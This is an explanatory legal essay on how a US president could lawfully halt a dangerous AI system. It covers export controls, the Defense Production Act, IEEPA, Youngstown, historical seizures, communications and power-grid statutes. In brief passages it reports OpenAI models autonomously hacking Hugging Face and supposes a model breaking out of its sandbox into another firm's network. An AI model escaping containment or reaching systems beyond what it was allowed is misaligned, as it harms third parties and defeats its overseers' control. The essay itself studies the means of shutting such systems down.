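# Presidential emergency powers in an acute AI crisis

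## What a president would need to stop, and where the power to do it comes from

Presidential emergency powers let a US president act in a crisis without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Almost all of them come from statutes that Congress wrote for other dangers, such as wars, strikes, shortages, and hostile foreign governments. Congress has passed no statute for stopping a dangerous artificial intelligence system, so a president who had to stop one in December 2026 would have to search the older laws for one that fits.

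The question became a practical one in the summer of 2026. In June, an export-control order from the Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models offline for everyone. In July, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the lawmakers cited a recent episode in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone intending it. As the legal scholar Frazier (2026) pointed out in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, it was still unclear in October who would use such a power, what they would shut down and when doing so would be justified.

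### Three test cases

The orders a president would need to give depend mostly on where the model is. The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, and people use it over the internet, so the company can withdraw access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

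Three hypothetical cases cover the ground.

In case 1, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is still in training, or only the company's own staff use it. Suppose engineers have begun to write code with an early version, and during a test it breaks out of its sealed environment and into another firm's network. The company wants to patch the problem and carry on, but the president wants it to halt the training run and lock its staff out of the model. The developer is the obvious party to order, because it knows what each machine holds. If it refuses, the government can turn to the cloud provider or whoever else owns the chips, and then to the electric utility.

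An order that halted only the training run would leave usable copies of the model behind. Developers train a frontier model by running many instances of the weights on different hardware, and they save checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, as they go. Case 1 is still the best time to act because, according to *The Closing Window*, restraining training is much easier than restraining use. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, released or not, a government has to monitor the use of computing power to be sure nobody is running it.

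Cutting power through the utility is a poor last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to a system that had escaped its operator. Officials would first have to find the hardware, then deal with on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues think this kind of shutdown is most plausible for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, and that if the firms involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

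In case 2, the public already uses the model, but the model is hosted. Suppose millions of people have access and an outside tester finds a way around the safeguards that makes the model produce working cyberattacks on request. One order to one company could end public access the same day. The developer may not want to obey, and its customers will lose a tool they depend on, but shutting off access is simple. Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of receiving the government's letter in June.

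In case 3, the model's weights are already public. Suppose a developer released an open-weight model a month ago, many thousands of people downloaded it, and researchers now find that a little cheap extra training makes it capable of competently guiding someone through making a pathogen. The developer can do little more than take down its own download page. To contain the model, the government would have to reach the websites that host copies, the cloud companies that rent out chips to run them, and the users, some of whom don't need cloud services to run the model and many of whom live in other countries.

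### Power from the Constitution and power from statute

A president can give an order only if the Constitution or a statute grants the power to give it. The best-known account of how these two sources fit together is Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government's lawyers had cited the clauses of the Constitution that vest "the executive Power" in the president, make the president commander in chief, and require the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. They also claimed an inherent power to deal with emergencies. Jackson found that none of these authorized the seizure. He wrote that the framers "knew what emergencies were" but made no express provision for extraordinary authority in a crisis, except to let the government suspend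 habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention) during rebellion or invasion.

Jackson's treatment of the commander in chief clause bears most directly on AI. He would have given a president the widest latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but not to use them at home over a lawful dispute between industry and labor. By that reasoning, a president has a good deal of room to act against a hostile state's AI system on servers abroad, but very little to send soldiers into a data center in Virginia whose owner has broken no law. The opinion does not settle the case of a system in Virginia that is itself attacking American networks, which falls somewhere between the two.

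Jackson then sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject, in a scheme that he himself called somewhat over-simplified.

When a president acts with express or implied authorization from Congress, presidential power is "at its maximum", and anyone challenging the action starts at a heavy disadvantage. A clear AI example would be a Commerce Department order requiring a company to get a license before it sends a frontier model's weights to a buyer overseas. Congress gave the executive branch power over technology exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights are the cleanest fit for that power because they are the actual item of technology.

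When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight". Compulsory government testing of every new model before release is probably an example. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reviewed the likeliest national-security statutes and found no clear basis for such an order. Jackson expected the outcome in this zone to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on theory, and he thought that inaction by Congress might even invite a president to act. This helps a president much more when the emergency is plain to everyone than when the evidence of danger is classified or the company's engineers dispute it.

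When a president acts against the will of Congress, Jackson wrote, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". He put Truman's steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided other ways to take over property and Truman had used none of them. An AI example might be an order forbidding Americans to download a foreign open-weight model, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law on economic dealings with foreigners. Congress later passed the Berman Amendments, which exempted "informational materials" from that law. If a court decided that published weights were informational materials, the president would be doing what Congress had ruled out. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, names these amendments as a main obstacle to shutting down computer programs under emergency powers.

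Whether Congress has authorized an AI order is often disputed. Rozenshtein finds at least a plausible statutory basis in export-control law for the June order to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, considers the order together with the review process the administration set up around it, and concludes that President Donald Trump took control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress. *The Law of Stop* (2026) records that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve.

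### Doing, forbidding, telling, taking and refusing to buy

Even with Congress's backing, a president can issue only the kinds of orders that the statute authorizes, and most emergency statutes authorize only some kinds.

The Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War law on industrial mobilization, is mainly a tool for ordering companies to do something. The government's power under the act to put its own orders at the front of a company's queue is well established. The act also has language about compelling companies to accept contracts and about allocating materials, services and facilities, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes that language as largely untested. In a crisis, a DPA order might get government engineers the computing power they need to study a dangerous model or defend against it.

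Stopping a model requires a prohibition, and the DPA is poorly suited to issuing one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that Congress meant the act to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them, and that model weights can't sensibly be treated as a scarce material because anyone who has them can copy them at will. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, is less certain that the act can't be used this way. It suggests that the government might order a company to prioritize other work over a dangerous model, which would come close to a ban. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely. The act's broad text supports such an order, but seventy years of practice weigh against it. Even in the coronavirus pandemic, officials used the priority power to get things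 made.

Export controls do let the government forbid some actions. It could use them to keep model weights from leaving the country, and perhaps to keep foreigners from using a hosted model. But they generally do not apply to software that its owner has already published without restrictions, so they do not cover most of case 3.

A demand for information doesn't stop anything by itself, but it may be how a president learns that case 1 is happening, since outsiders cannot see a model that has never left the company. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the DPA to order developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Trump later revoked that order.

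Taking property means seizing it or buying it against the owner's will. A government that took over a data center could switch it off, which would matter in case 1 and to some extent in case 2. Taking the weights would achieve less, because seizing one copy would not affect any others.

Refusing to buy a company's AI for government use requires the least legal authority and stops the least. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools after the company refused to let the military use its models without conditions. Such an order can cost a company a great deal of money, but every other customer can still use the model.

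IEEPA authorizes many kinds of order, but only in limited circumstances. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court counted nine verbs in the statute's central grant of power, including "investigate", "compel" and "prohibit", and treated each as a distinct action. But the threat must come mostly from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property involved. There may be no such interest when an American company trains a model on American chips for its own use.

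### How courts read an old law applied to a new technology

Any of these orders would rely on statutory language that Congress wrote for other purposes, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to apply such language to new situations.

One obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show "clear congressional authorization" when the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political significance. Vague statutory language is not enough. In 2022 the Supreme Court used this reasoning against a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans based on a workplace safety law, and against a plan to move the nation's power supply away from coal. In 2023 it held that authority to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt.

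*Learning Resources*, decided in February 2026, came closest to the subject of emergencies. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two colleagues, relied on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes, noting that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student debt case. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Because only three justices signed the passage on emergencies, it is not a holding of the Court, but a lawyer defending an AI order would be unwise to count on an emergency exception.

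How much this matters depends on the size of the order. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a general system of government approval for AI models would raise a major question, given private investment of more than $100 billion in 2024, and they conclude that no agency now has the authority to restrict open weights or access to hosted models. A nationwide halt to frontier training would surely meet the same objection. An order taking one model offline for two weeks is a much smaller claim of power, and a court might see no major question in it. The president also has more room where foreign affairs are involved. Roberts refused an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, but he left open whether other powers that touch foreign affairs might qualify for one, so export controls may be somewhat safer. The outlook is worse for case 3. *The Supreme Court's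 Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The other obstacle is who decides what a statute means. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was permissible. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still consider an agency's view, especially on facts within its expertise, and they give it more weight if it is thorough and consistent over time. Congress can still leave a decision to an agency's discretion, in which case the court determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

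In Case 2, the Commerce Department might decide that a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model in California is receiving an "export". Under *Chevron*, a court might have had to accept that as one permissible reading. Now the department has to persuade the judge, and its past practice weakens its argument. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet, which is why, Rozenshtein notes, the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

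However, *Loper Bright* interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. That act does not cover orders that the president gives personally, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the act's judicial review provisions. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore probably have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond anything the statute allows, and its model would already be offline when it made that argument.

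## Government seizures and shutdowns of private industry, 1917 to 2001

When the federal government has used emergency power against private industry, it has usually taken over a business to keep it running, because a war effort needed what the business produced. Much more rarely, it has ordered a business to stop. A president facing a dangerous AI system would want to stop it, so the shutdowns are the closer precedents, but most of the law on what a president can do to an unwilling company comes from the takeovers.

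### Takeovers to keep a business running

By December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, freight traffic had jammed around the eastern ports. President Woodrow Wilson announced on December 26 that the government would take over the railroads, and it did so two days later. He could act that quickly because an army funding act of 1916 already let a president take control of transportation systems in wartime. The railroads' own employees kept running the trains. Congress settled compensation afterwards, in March 1918, by guaranteeing the companies their average operating income from three earlier years. The government returned the lines in March 1920.

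Wilson needed a new statute before he could take over the telephone and telegraph lines. Congress passed one in July 1918, he issued his proclamation within a week, and the Post Office controlled the lines from August 1 until the following summer. North Dakota and South Dakota objected to the rates federal officials were charging, but the Supreme Court upheld both takeovers in 1919.

The 1944 seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company, had weaker legal support. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. In April, President Franklin Roosevelt sent the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago offices, and soldiers carried Avery out of the building. The government soon returned the property, but in December the Army seized the company's stores and warehouses in several cities. Roosevelt relied on the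 War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which covered plants equipped to produce goods the war effort might need, but Montgomery Ward was mainly a retailer. A federal judge ruled in January 1945 that the act did not cover a retailer, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in June. The Army kept control of the stores during the litigation and left in October, before the Supreme Court could settle the question. An AI company disputing the meaning of an old statute might likewise lose control of its servers for most of a year, even if its reading of the law was correct.

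In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures like these, each time with limits. Some statutes applied only in war or when war was imminent, and some allowed seizure only after an owner had refused to supply what the government needed. Congress also usually wrote detailed rules on payment.

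### The steel mills, 1952

President Truman acted without such a statute. In late 1951 the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, whose report did not resolve it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all of their weapons contained steel.

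A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, directing Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made the companies' own presidents his operating managers, and the companies could go on paying dividends. But he now had the power to set the wages and working conditions in dispute.

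Truman had other options. The Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act (DPA) both let a president take property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. Its lawyers called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The DPA's requisition power has since lapsed. Truman could also have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which provided for court orders delaying a strike for up to 80 days. While writing that law, Congress considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes, but the House rejected the idea by more than three to one.

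Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies sued, and on April 30 a district judge ordered the government to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended that order the same day, so the government still held the mills when the Supreme Court heard the case on May 12.

On June 2 the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, though Congress could have passed one, and Black, like Jackson, found no support for it in the president's constitutional powers. The government returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

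Jackson's three categories became the standard test of presidential power, but two other concurrences also bear on an AI emergency. Justice William O. Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because the Constitution requires compensation and only Congress can raise the money. On this view, a president could take over a data center and ask Congress to ratify the decision later, but the seizure would be unlawful until Congress agreed.

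Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property "only for a short, explicitly temporary period" if the seizure would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A president who took control of a runaway system's servers for ten days while Congress debated could cite that passage, but it would be weak support because Frankfurter did not decide the question. Ten days might be enough to copy the evidence and shut the system down.

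### Orders to stop: gold mines and aircraft

The closest precedent for halting an industry is the closure of American gold mines during the Second World War. In 1942 the mines that produced copper and other war metals were short of machinery and skilled miners. The War Production Board, the agency that directed wartime industry, had already given gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. On October 8 it issued Limitation Order L-208, which required operators of nonessential gold mines to close "in the shortest possible time". They had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except basic maintenance. The smallest mines could keep working at a low rate. Operators could appeal by letter if the order caused them exceptional hardship, and those who wilfully disobeyed it risked a fine or prison. The board revoked the order on June 30, 1945.

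The board probably lacked the authority to close the mines outright, because its power came from a law on allocating scarce materials. When the owners sued for compensation, the chief judge of the Court of Claims, dissenting in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, conceded that the sentence ordering the mines to close was invalid. But he thought this made no practical difference, because the order also barred the mines from using critical materials, which was a valid use of the allocation power and would have shut them anyway.

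A president could try the same approach with AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the DPA's allocation power to monopolize the necessary computing resources, which would amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Such an order would restrict chips as L-208 restricted drills. But L-208 applied during a world war, when gold and copper mines were competing for the same drills. A president who cut off a company's chips because its model was dangerous would have to explain what shortage the order relieved.

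The grounding of civil aircraft on September 11, 2001 was far faster. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest suitable airport. It had already stopped takeoffs nationwide. Around 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and commercial flights began to return two days later. Ben Sliney, on his first day as the agency's national operations manager, gave the order without waiting for a presidential decision.

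Sliney could order the ground stop because Congress had long before put the FAA in charge of the country's airspace, and because controllers were already in contact with the airliners they had to bring down. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI models, and nobody has a live list of every place where one is running. The ground stop is good evidence that the government can halt an entire industry in a morning when a regulator with the right powers already exists, but much weaker evidence that a president could do so while improvising both the powers and the means of carrying them out.

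### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". An AI company's chance of collecting compensation would depend heavily on whether officials took over its operations or only ordered it to stop them.

In 1943 the government took over a coal mine to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the seizure was a taking, even though it was temporary. The owner recovered only the part of its losses that the lower court attributed to government operation, which was the cost of a wage increase ordered by the War Labor Board.

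The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the gold mine owners in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), finding no taking and therefore no right to compensation. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if they won. Officials had only wanted scarce equipment and workers to go elsewhere. They had never occupied or used the mines, and they did not need the gold. The Court accepted that a regulation can reduce a property's value so much that it becomes a taking, but said that losing the most profitable use of a property is not necessarily enough. It was especially reluctant to order payment for temporary wartime restrictions when so many people had lost their lives without compensation.

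If federal engineers took over a data center and used its chips to study a dangerous model, the government would owe the owner for the use of the property, even if they stayed only a week. If a lawful order only required the owner to leave the machines switched off, the owner would keep the building, the chips and the weights, and under *Central Eureka* might receive no compensation. A president worried about the cost would therefore have a reason to order the data center shut down instead of seizing it.

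The company could still argue for compensation, because there might be no war and a pause can do more damage to an AI company than to a gold mine, where the ore will still be there in three years. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, note that frontier models lose their value within months as newer ones appear. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have weighed the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. This test helps a company whose model becomes worthless during the pause. But in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, so a stoppage of a few weeks would probably cost the government little.

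An unauthorized order is unlawful even if the government pays the owner. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies should seek compensation later. The justices disagreed, partly because damage to a working business is hard to measure and partly because they doubted the companies could recover any money for an unlawful seizure. A company that believed an AI order had no legal basis would do better to ask a judge to block it than to sue for compensation.

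### Why weights are harder to hold than a mill

A government that takes over a data center cannot be sure that it holds the only copy of a model's weights, whereas a steel mill is in one place and an inspector can see from the road whether a gold mine is working. If the model is unreleased (case 1), officials might still find every copy if the staff cooperate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centers, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

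The other difficulty is keeping the staff. When Truman seized the steel mills, their managers and workers stayed and kept making steel. A former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this would not work with an AI company, because the government could replace the chief executive but couldn't make researchers stay or work hard. Much of what keeps a lab at the frontier is knowledge that its researchers have never written down. Many of them are rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

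This is a strong objection to running an AI company under government control. It is a weaker objection to shutting one down, since a president who wants to end a training run does not need the researchers to be productive. But the government would need some of them for a few days to find the checkpoints and explain what the model had been doing. It would also have to worry about where they went next, because they might rebuild the same system at another company or in another country. In 1942 officials hoped that gold miners would move to the copper mines, but few did.

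jhallard admits that the staff's leverage may be shrinking. As labs automate more of their research, a government might need only a small group of executives to cooperate, and it has long experience of managing those at defense contractors.

### Calls for presidential control of AI companies

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, written after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, proposes that the president use war powers to put government-paid directors on the boards of leading AI companies. These directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and report on dangers to national security. The article argues that the steel case does not rule this out, because steelmakers were not building something that might threaten the existence of the state, and because gathering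 information leaves a company in private hands.

The point about information is stronger, though directors without votes could not stop a training run. The steel decision weakens the argument about the danger, because Truman also said he was averting a national catastrophe, and Douglas replied that the emergency "did not create power". The article also suggests that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. That is no longer a claim about lawful power, though it may be an argument about what a president should do.

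Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should nationalize AI companies through the Defense Production Act and pay the owners nothing, because a few rich men should not control a weapon of mass destruction. The Fifth Amendment prohibits taking the companies without compensation.

The government could take over a company more cheaply by seizing only the shares that control it. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, examined the structure that Anthropic planned for its stock market listing, in which one special share would appoint most of the board and another would carry 50.1% of the votes. Neither share would have a claim on the company's economic value, so the government might gain control for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking. It could then halt a training run by instructing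 management, without needing a statutory power to prohibit one. Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and engineers to leave, and thinks a court might be skeptical of such a novel seizure. If the president acted without Congress, the shareholders could also cite *Youngstown*, because paying less for a takeover would not give the president the legal authority for one.

Schneier and Sanders also favor public ownership, but for economic reasons. They would have the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if stock market investors reject them, with Congress overseeing the research. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that public ownership would replace competition with political decisions and endanger free speech. These are serious objections to the government owning an AI company for years, but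 they are weaker against a two-week shutdown.

Formal seizure looks unlikely for practical reasons too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property that officials could not resolve quickly. It predicts that the government will tighten its control in stages but leave the companies in private hands, and will consider a takeover only if those measures fail or a crisis, such as a catastrophic cyberattack or biological incident, changes the politics.

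## Cutting off communications and electricity under the laws of 1934 and 1935

A president who did not want to take over an AI company could try to cut off its data centers' network connections and electricity. Other companies usually supply both, and they might obey more readily than the AI company would. Congress gave the executive branch emergency powers over communications in the Communications Act of 1934 and over electricity in the Federal Power Act of 1935. A president could use the Communications Act to close a data center's cables in wartime. An amendment to the Federal Power Act might allow the government to disconnect a data center being used to attack the power grid. In most other situations, neither law would do much to stop a dangerous model.

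### What a president can close under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 606, under the heading "War powers of President". It gives the President separate powers over defense messages, radio and wires, each with its own conditions for use.

While the United States is at war, the president can order telephone companies and other carriers to put essential defense messages first. Such an order might help officials communicate during a crisis, but it wouldn't shut anything down.

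The radio power is the easiest to trigger. The president can use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency". It allows the president to close a radio station, remove its equipment or hand the station to a government department. A cell tower is a radio station, so the power probably extends to mobile phone service. It also covers other devices that emit radio waves, but only if they could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Congress clarified that part in 1951, when officials feared that Soviet bombers would find American cities by following radio signals.

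The president can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The power lasts until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress ends it sooner by a resolution that does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down a similar device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so it is doubtful that Congress could end the power this way. Congress does not have to declare war first, and courts rarely second-guess a president's judgment about a foreign threat. But an accident at an American AI company is not a threat of war in any ordinary sense. The president would have a much better argument if a hostile government stole a model's weights and used them against American networks.

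The government must pay for any equipment it uses or controls. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low can take 75 percent of it and sue for more. The section does not require payment for equipment that the government only closes, so the owner of a closed cable would have to argue that the Constitution requires it, as the gold mine owners argued unsuccessfully in 1958.

A company that willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $5,000, which would be too small to deter an AI developer. Its executives might take the order more seriously, because an individual can go to prison for up to a year, or up to twenty years if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

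### How Roosevelt used it

Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations. The notes in the U.S. Code list the order and record that President Truman revoked it in 1947. The Institute for Law & AI is therefore mistaken when it states in its 2024 memo that no one has ever used the radio power.

At the time of Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt had no such power over wires, because the law that let Wilson take over the telephone lines in 1918 had expired. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), recommended an amendment to grant it. The committee pointed out that radio and wire circuits often formed a single route, so controlling one without the other would not work. The Army also could not negotiate contracts with several thousand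 independent telephone companies in an emergency. Congress passed the amendment in January 1942.

The committee noted in its report that companies outside the communications business owned thousands of miles of wire, which suggests that Congress meant the power to reach private networks as well as public carriers. The committee also said that no agency planned to take over communications in general, and that the president needed the power for "particular instances". An order closing the lines to one dangerous data center would fit that purpose better than a national internet shutdown.

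### The "internet kill switch" debate and cell service shutdowns

In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Critics called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a broader power with fewer limits, and that their bill would make presidents less likely to use it. Lieberman weakened his case by saying on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability.

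In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access during mass protests. The senators introduced a new version of their bill the following month, with a clause stating that the president had no authority to shut down the internet, even under section 706. Congress passed neither version and left section 706 unchanged. Many people on both sides of the debate assumed that the section covered the internet, but no court has ruled on the question.

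The government has a working procedure for cutting off cell service. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials shut down service in New York's road tunnels without warning the carriers, causing considerable confusion. The government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006. State or federal homeland security officials send a request to a national coordinating center, which asks questions to check that the threat is real and then contacts the carriers. The center uses a similar process to restore service. The Department of Homeland Security has kept most of the procedure's text secret, which a federal appeals court approved in 2015.

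The department describes the procedure as voluntary, and it is meant for threats such as bombs set off by phone. It would not stop an AI model, but it shows how much faster a cutoff can happen when officials and companies agree in advance on who can request one and who must check the facts. The government has announced nothing comparable for data centers.

### Is a data center a "facility or station for wire communication"?

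In the 1934 act, Congress defined wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire or cable. The definition includes the facilities, equipment and services incidental to the transmission, such as those for receiving and delivering messages.

The government's best argument is that the servers running a hosted model could count as facilities for wire communication. A user's question travels by cable to a data center, and the servers there send an answer back the same way.

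The problem with this argument is that most of the servers' work happens between the two messages. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), a federal appeals court considered a rule about what digital televisions could do with broadcasts after receiving them. It held that the Federal Communications Commission's general authority over wire and radio communication did not cover devices when they were not engaged in transmission. By that reasoning, a data center's routers and fiber lines are wire facilities, but the chips that run the model probably are not.

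The argument is even weaker for a training run. The chips in a training cluster exchange signals through miles of cable, but if that made the cluster a communication station, two office computers joined by a wire would be one too, and the president could close them. Few judges would read the law that broadly after *Loper Bright*.

Even on the narrow reading, a president could close the fiber lines into a data center during a war. This would end public access to a model hosted only there (case 2). In case 1, it would keep an escaping system from reaching other networks, but a training run inside the building would continue, and employees on site could still use the model. Closing cables would do almost nothing about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded (case 3), since many of them can run it without a connection.

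Analysts who have looked for AI powers in section 706 have mostly dismissed it. The Institute for Law & AI considered the radio power, which does not require a war. Computer chips emit weak radio waves in the range that the law covers, so the word "device" could arguably include most servers. To meet the five-mile requirement, the institute imagines applying the section to machines that run AI systems capable of aiding navigation. It doubts that courts would accept this and thinks the government is unlikely to try. The doubt seems right, because Congress was worried about radio signals that could guide enemy aircraft, and a server that can answer questions about maps does not send out such signals.

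In May 2026, Ball and Frazier briefly rejected the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory government review of new models, because they thought this would stretch the law further than courts would allow. A power to close or commandeer communications equipment is a poor basis for a testing program. But neither analysis covers the strongest use of the section, which is a president closing the cables to one building during a war.

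### Emergency orders to supply electricity

Cutting off the electricity would stop both the training run and the public service, if the data center had no other source of power. In wartime, or after finding that an emergency exists, the secretary of energy can use Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to require temporary connections between power systems and to require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity will best meet the emergency. The emergency can be a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of equipment to produce or transmit it, or one arising from "other causes".

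The secretary can issue an order without notice or a hearing. Many orders last only a few days. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires within 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

Since May 2025, the Department of Energy has used these orders to keep open old coal plants that their owners had planned to close. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists plants in Michigan, Indiana, Washington state and Colorado. Michigan and several public interest groups challenged the first order, which covered the 1,331-megawatt J.H. Campbell plant. At a May 2026 hearing, appeals court judges pressed both sides on how to define an energy emergency, S&P Global reported. The administration argued that it alone can decide whether one exists, according to Inside Climate News. The Niskanen Center (2025), a policy institute, had argued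 in a brief that the law covers only specific emergencies, not conditions that arise in the normal course of planning for future supply.

If courts accepted the administration's position, a secretary could more easily declare that a dangerous AI system was an emergency from "other causes". But the secretary could still only require connections or the supply of electricity, and a shutdown would mean disconnecting the system or cutting off its electricity.

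### The 2026 orders on data centers' backup generators

In 2026, the department began applying section 202(c) to data centers themselves. During a winter storm in January, it authorized ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026) gives the department's estimate that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Within days, the department issued similar orders for Duke Energy in the Carolinas and for PJM, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

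The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) shows how these orders work. In May, unusually hot weather arrived while some power plants and transmission lines were out of service. PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at the peak on May 18. It asked for permission to make data centers with backup generators use them "rather than grid power" to avoid cutting off homes.

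The department agreed the next day. PJM could order the generators to run as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, when operators start cutting off customers. The order lasted three days and exempted generators that served a critical need, including those at military sites, hospitals, 911 call centers and water plants.

The department issued more such orders for PJM over the following months. One covered the heat wave of June 30 to July 3 and extended to battery storage, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). Others followed in September and October. On November 18, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026) announced a more traditional order, which lets a generating unit in Maryland run through the end of December.

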